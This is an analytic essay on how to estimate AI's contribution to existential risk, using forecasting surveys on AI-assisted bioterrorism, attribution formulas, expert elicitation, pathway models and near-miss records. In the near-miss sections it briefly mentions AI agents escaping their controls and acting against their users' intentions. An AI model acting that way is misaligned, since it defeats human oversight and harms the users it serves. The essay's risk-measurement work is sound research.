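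The main argument against recovery is that the first industrial revolution used coal and ores that were easy to reach, and people have already dug up much of them. Scrap could replace the ores, but coal is harder to replace. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considers recovery likely, but he still wants people to leave some easily mined coal in the ground in case survivors need it. A society without coal might industrialise more slowly, using charcoal and water power, or it might remain agricultural. Nobody has tried to industrialise without coal, so it is hard to say how much its absence would matter.

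A second disaster could also strike before the survivors had recovered. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of a world so weakened by nuclear war that it could not divert an asteroid. That combination is extremely unlikely, because the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting Earth in the next century is only about 1 in 120,000. A biological weapon released during the war is a more serious concern. Modern cities would quickly become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries. This would make a collapse deadlier, but it is no reason to expect the survivors' descendants to go thousands of years without recovering.

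The arguments that civilisation would recover seem stronger, though nobody can test them, and they don't show what kind of civilisation would emerge. It might be more cruel than ours, and it would eventually have to face nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI again.

### When a large danger adds little existential risk

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major nuclear war this century, and one in a hundred such wars would lead to an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 0.1%, the same as Ord's estimate. If AI doubled the chance of war, it would add ten percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe but only 0.1 percentage points to existential risk.

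AI could do more harm if it made disasters worse as well as more likely. A language model that helps someone grow a known virus mainly affects the chance of an epidemic, whereas a tool that helped design a far deadlier virus would also raise the chance that nobody survived. AI that leaves people less able to cope without electricity or imported food would raise that chance too. The second term in the formula is so low that it could rise tenfold and still be small, but the total would also rise tenfold.

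Even if none of this happened, raising the probability of the war by ten percentage points would mean 100 million expected deaths if the war killed a billion people. That is more than died in the Second World War, and preventing it would be worth an enormous effort even to someone certain that humanity would recover. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. He also thinks people can support research on making AI safe without believing that AI could cause extinction.

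## How AI's contribution could be measured

How much AI adds to existential risk depends on the world we compare ours with. That could be a world with no AI, one in which AI stopped improving at today's level, or one with the same AI but better rules.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that in 2030 the chance of a large epidemic caused by people is 0.4% a year. All the figures here are invented.

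| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | AI's contribution | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5% | −0.1 points | Has AI made the world more dangerous overall? |
| AI frozen at today's level | 0.35% | +0.05 points | What does further progress add? |
| Well-governed AI | 0.2% | +0.2 points | How much could better rules achieve? |

In this example, AI makes the world safer than it would be without AI, perhaps because it helps laboratories recognise outbreaks, but better rules would halve the remaining risk. It could therefore be right to call AI both a security factor and a risk factor.

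A world without AI is the hardest baseline to imagine, because it would have no spam filters or recommender systems, and the people who built them would have done something else. A world where AI stopped advancing is easier to imagine, but the risk would still change as people found new uses for existing models. For the well-governed baseline, we have to say which rules it includes and whether a government could enforce them. Otherwise, we could make our estimate of AI's contribution as large as we liked by imagining perfect rules.

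Published estimates don't always fit one of these baselines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which experts' median forecast of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. The 0.3% already included some chance of very capable AI. Suppose the experts gave AI a 10% chance of matching the virologists by then. The risk without that capability would have to be about 0.17% for the overall risk to be 0.3% (0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%). The capability would then multiply the risk by about nine, instead of the five obtained by comparing 1.5% with 0.3%. This correction is only rough, because medians need not average out in this way.

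The same survey allows a cleaner comparison with the well-governed baseline because it holds AI's capabilities constant. For a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the median forecast was 1.25% without strong safeguards and 0.4% with them. The difference of 0.85 percentage points is an estimate of the safeguards' effect.

### More disasters and worse outcomes

To separate the effect of more frequent disasters from the effect of worse ones, take a single hazard, such as an engineered epidemic. Let $p$ be the chance that it happens in a given year and $e$ the chance that it then becomes existential. Write 0 for the baseline and 1 for the world with AI. The risk that AI adds is

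$$p_1e_1 - p_0e_0 = (p_1 - p_0)\,e_0 + p_1(e_1 - e_0)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of more frequent epidemics. The second is the effect of each epidemic being more dangerous, for instance because AI has weakened the response.

We can use the pandemic forecast for $p$, treating 0.3% as the baseline despite the problem above and 1.5% as the risk with AI. There is no comparable forecast for $e$, so we assume it rises from 0.1% to 0.12%. The first term is then 1.2% × 0.1%, or 0.0012% a year, and the second is 1.5% × 0.02%, or 0.0003%. They add up to 0.0015% a year, or about 1 in 67,000.

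We could also split the same total differently, by first working out what a weaker response would add if epidemics were still as rare as before. That would be 0.3% × 0.02%, or 0.00006%, and more frequent epidemics would account for the rest. A weaker response is therefore responsible for either 20% or 4% of the added risk, depending on which change we consider first. Most of the difference comes from epidemics that AI both causes and makes worse, which belong equally to both parts.

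The second term can also be negative. Suppose the extra epidemics come from novices growing known viruses, and each has only a 0.01% chance of becoming existential, while the others still have a 0.1% chance. The average chance across all epidemics, $e_1$, would then be 0.028%. AI would make epidemics five times as common but add only 0.00012% a year to existential risk, less than a tenth of the original result. To estimate $e_1$, we need to know what kind of epidemics AI would cause as well as how well society would respond.

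### The least-known number

The estimate depends most on $e_0$. If we keep everything else the same, including the assumption that AI raises $e$ by a fifth, the result changes like this:

| Assumed $e_0$ | Existential risk added by AI per year | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.0015% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.00015% | 1 in 670,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.000015% | 1 in 6.7 million |

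By comparison, replacing the 1.5% forecast with 0.7%, which forecasters gave if AI clearly helped novices in the laboratory, would only cut the result to about a third. Nearly all the research on AI and pandemics concerns $p$, but the uncertainty about $e_0$ is hundreds of times larger.

One possible source for $e_0$ is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other about such risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses its results to estimate how dangerous new biology is. The superforecasters gave about a 1% chance by 2100 to a biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and a 0.01% chance or less to extinction. On these figures, at most one such catastrophe in a hundred would cause extinction.

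If one in ten of the epidemics in the forecast killed a tenth of humanity, $e_0$ would be at most 0.1%, and if one in a thousand did, it would be at most 0.001%. The true value could be higher, because these forecasts leave out collapses from which survivors never recover.

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century implies that a much higher share of such epidemics would end in existential catastrophe. At a yearly chance of 0.3%, we would expect about 0.3 such epidemics in a hundred years, so roughly one in nine would have to end that way. Ord may expect the yearly chance to rise, which would lower this share, but it would have to rise a great deal to bring his estimate close to the superforecasters'.

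### What share of the risk comes from AI

The attributable share is the fraction of a risk that would disappear if AI were at its baseline. For epidemics it is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{1.5\% - 0.3\%}{1.5\%} = 80\%$$

On these figures, four out of five epidemics in the world with AI would not have happened at the baseline. This does not mean that investigators could identify those four, or that AI accounted for 80% of the effort behind each one.

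The share is easier to estimate than the amount of existential risk, because $e_0$ cancels out. If $e$ is a fifth higher with AI, as above, AI's share of the existential risk from epidemics is 83% whether $e_0$ is 1% or 0.001%. This also makes the share easy to misuse, since saying that AI accounts for 83% of the existential risk from engineered epidemics sounds alarming even if that risk is close to zero.

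AI's share of a risk can also be similar in two estimates that differ on the size of the risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and the record of similar events. It considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them to plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, another version of the same report, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. AI's share is 85% in the first version and 83% in the second, although the risk with AI is two-thirds higher in the first. The first version also estimates 12,000 additional deaths a year on average, which works out at about 1.4 million per epidemic, a terrible toll but far below that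 of an existential catastrophe.

Because contributions overlap, the shares of several causes can add up to more than 100%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, the risk is 1.25%. Without AI's help to non-experts it might be 0.3%, so AI's share is 76%. With strong safeguards it would be 0.4%, so the share of missing safeguards is 68%. The shares add up to 144% because many of the epidemics need both capable AI and missing safeguards. Dividing the overlap equally would bring the total down to 100%, but a government could no longer use the shares to see how much risk it could remove by dealing with one cause.

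### Asking forecasters

Researchers have several ways to find numbers for these formulas, and have tried some of them on AI.

| Method | What it yields | Tried on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | The chance of a disaster if AI can do a particular thing | Yes, for epidemics |
| Structured expert judgement | A range for AI's influence, and the reasons experts disagree | In part, for cyber-attacks |
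| Causal graphs and pathway models | The routes to harm and, if quantified, the risk along each | Yes, with numbers mainly for cyber-attacks |
| Near-miss records | How often a disaster almost happens | Only piecemeal |
| Scenarios with underwriting | How often an imagined disaster would happen, and its cost | No |

Conditional forecasts give $p$ most directly. Their main weakness, as with the virology forecast, is that the condition can also change what forecasters expect of AI in general. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about a condition that reveals little about AI in general, such as a safety law that passed or failed by one vote.

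The laboratory trial with novices was a rare chance to check such forecasters. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters came closest to the results. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 8% for the internet group and 16% for the AI group, though the forecast for the AI group was still about three times too high. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

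The 15 most accurate respondents thought a large outbreak somewhat less likely than the others did. Their median forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10% once they knew the trial's results. This is a reason to lower $p$ a little, though accurately predicting how students perform in a laboratory does not guarantee accuracy about terrorists. Respondents also agreed more closely after seeing the results and each other's forecasts, but they may have just moved towards the group rather than learned from the evidence.

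Experts can differ widely when they have nothing to check their estimates against. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates of existential risk from AI by 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the result.

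Language models' answers to the same question had a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Newer models agreed even more closely. Their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same text. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from human experts with estimates from experts simulated by a language model. As the AI under discussion became more capable, the human estimates gave more weight to extreme outcomes, while the simulated ones showed no clear pattern. Researchers who replaced people with language models could therefore miss uncertainty about extreme outcomes, which matters most for existential risk.

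### Experts who disagree

A study of climate change and war shows how to get more out of experts than a single number. Researchers had argued for years about whether climate contributes to armed conflict. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) addressed the dispute by bringing together 11 leading scholars from several disciplines, including some who had published opposite conclusions. Each was interviewed for six to eight hours, and the group then spent two days discussing the results. The interviews and discussion filled 950 pages of transcript.

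The experts considered only organised conflict within countries, since wars between states have different causes. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century were between 3% and 20%, and every expert's range included 10%. They also ranked 16 possible causes of conflict, and judged poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence much more important than climate. Climate ranked low for influence, and it was the cause whose influence they were most uncertain about.

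This is a better result than an average because it shows what people who disagreed in public agreed on. It also shows that they had low confidence in their understanding of how climate leads to conflict. The causes of conflict they considered most sensitive to climate, such as economic shocks, were not the ones they considered most important overall.

On average, they thought climate had substantially increased the risk in 5% of past conflicts. They were less certain about the future. For a world four degrees warmer, they put the probability of a substantial increase at 26%, with individual answers between 10% and 50%. None of these figures is an attributable share, because climate can "influence" a conflict that would have happened without it.

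A similar group for AI and nuclear war could include specialists in nuclear command, AI developers, historians of past crises, and supporters and critics of the risk-factor view. They could rank AI against other causes of war, such as territorial disputes and the end of arms control, and state separately how uncertain they were about each ranking. Nobody appears to have done this for AI's effect on existential risk.

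The main difficulty is the lack of evidence. Mach and colleagues' experts had a century of wars to draw on, and their estimates still differed by a factor of almost seven. Experts on AI would have no nuclear war involving AI to study. A long discussion would help them find out why they disagree, but it could not replace the missing evidence. They might also agree too easily if the organisers invited only people who already considered AI dangerous.

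### Pathway models

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph and the flowcharts for six kinds of risk in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* show routes to harm but do not quantify them. Regulators can still use them to find where a single intervention would block several routes.

The next step is to put numbers on the map. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how the research organisation SaferAI does this. They first choose scenarios by attacker, target and method, and then split each scenario into four factors:

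$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \Pr(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Experts estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how it would change if an AI model reached a certain score on a test. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations of values from those ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

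Measuring AI's effect on each step of an attack can reveal small effects that add up across several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time, although no single step has become much easier. Testing only one step would miss most of this increase.

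SaferAI has applied the method to cyber-attacks, where harm is measured in dollars and there are many incidents to compare predictions with. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly damage hardly changes, the model is probably wrong. There is far less data for epidemics. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but not a very tight one. If no deliberate attack has caused an epidemic with 100,000 deaths in 80 years, we can rule out a constant yearly chance above about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Both 0.3% and 1.5% are well below that limit, so the record doesn't rule out either.

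A pathway model also covers only the routes its developers have thought of, so its total may be too low. Its baseline concerns attackers' use of AI, so it measures uplift well but not AI's net effect, since defenders use AI too. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Those risks include most of the accumulative pathway and probably the effect of social media on institutions.

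### Near misses

Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of dangerous incidents from pilots and air traffic controllers to help airlines learn from accidents that almost happened. The reports are confidential because people would say less if they expected punishment. A similar record could cover nuclear false alarms, laboratory leaks and AI agents that escaped their controls.

Suppose serious false alarms rose from four a year to eight after armed forces introduced AI. Over five years we would expect 40 instead of 20, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

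To estimate risk from near misses, we need to know how many occur and how often one would turn into a disaster, and AI might change both. The count can also mislead if people start looking harder. If METR's count of AI agents acting against their users' intentions doubled next year, agents might have become more dangerous, companies might have become more open, or there might be twice as many agents. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would have to count the hours that agents worked and keep the reporting rules the same from year to year.

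### Imagined disasters

None of these methods deals well with a disaster nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic way to look for such disasters. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. The process then repeats with a new story.

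The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It also specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the details gave insurers a specific scenario to work from.

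Carpenter and colleagues add the scenarios together. If scenario $k$ happens $\lambda_k$ times a year on average and causes an average loss of $\xi_k$, then

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \sum_k \lambda_k \xi_k$$

Suppose the team imagines an AI-assisted attack on the power grid that would happen once in 500 years and cost $200 billion. The attack adds $400 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it would miss $300 million of that loss on average.

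Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is sensible because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. The underwriters can decide that a frightening scenario has almost no chance of happening. A precise scenario also shows where someone could have stopped the disaster, which may be more useful than the estimate.

The case that the exercise improves estimates is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that analysts who skip the exercise underestimate the risk, but the model measures their error against the exercise's own estimate and does not show that this estimate is accurate. The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because it covered losses but not the probability of an attack. Insurers have long experience with the cost of damaged buildings, but none with how often AI systems help cause catastrophes.

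The model deliberately leaves out slow changes, so it cannot measure a gradual loss of trust or of human influence. It also treats disasters as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that one may lead to another. *Dark Speculation* is a proposal and reports no trial on AI. A trial would be fairly cheap, and it could help estimate $e$ if the writers continued each story after the disaster. They could describe which communities escape infection and what the survivors eat. Specialists in epidemics and farming could replace the underwriters.

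### What would change the estimate

A decade without a large epidemic would be weak evidence, just as a decade without a nuclear war would be. Suppose we think it equally likely that AI has raised the yearly chance of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% and that it has made no difference. The chance of ten years without one would be 86% in the first case and 97% in the second. Our confidence that AI had raised the risk should therefore fall only from 50% to 47%.

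A new laboratory trial could change our minds much faster. Suppose that if AI has raised the risk, there is a 50% chance that a quarter of novices with AI will complete the core tasks, and that if it hasn't, the chance is 5%. If a quarter did complete them, and far fewer people succeeded without AI, our confidence that AI has raised the risk should rise from 50% to 91%. These probabilities are guesses, but a trial would be useful even if they were quite wrong.

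The observations in this table would be evidence about different parts of the formula. The thresholds are suggestions, and researchers should choose their own thresholds before they see any results.

| What to observe | Would raise the estimate | Would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A larger repeat of the laboratory trial with current models ($p_1$) | At least 25% of the AI group complete the core tasks, against about 5% of the internet group | The groups differ by less than 3 points |
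| Test orders for disguised fragments of dangerous DNA ($p_1$) | Suppliers fill at least twice as many orders when AI designed the disguise | AI-based screening stops at least twice as many orders as the present kind |
| Serious nuclear false alarms in the five years after AI is introduced ($p_1$) | The number that reach national leaders doubles | The number halves, and officers still check each alarm against a second source |
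| Outbreak response in regions that adopt AI at different times ($e_1$) | AI-made falsehoods reduce vaccination by at least 5 points | Regions with AI detect outbreaks at least a week earlier |
| The United Nations panel on nuclear war, due to report in 2027 ($e_0$) | It finds that most soot from burning modern cities would reach the stratosphere | It finds that rain would remove most of the soot within days |

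The outbreak comparison would be most convincing if governments chose at random which regions got the new tools first. Otherwise the regions that adopted AI early might also be the ones with the best hospitals.

Some research outside AI could change the estimate of AI's contribution more than another test of a language model would. This includes the United Nations panel's work and research on whether isolated communities could survive a pandemic or whether survivors could grow enough food after a nuclear war.
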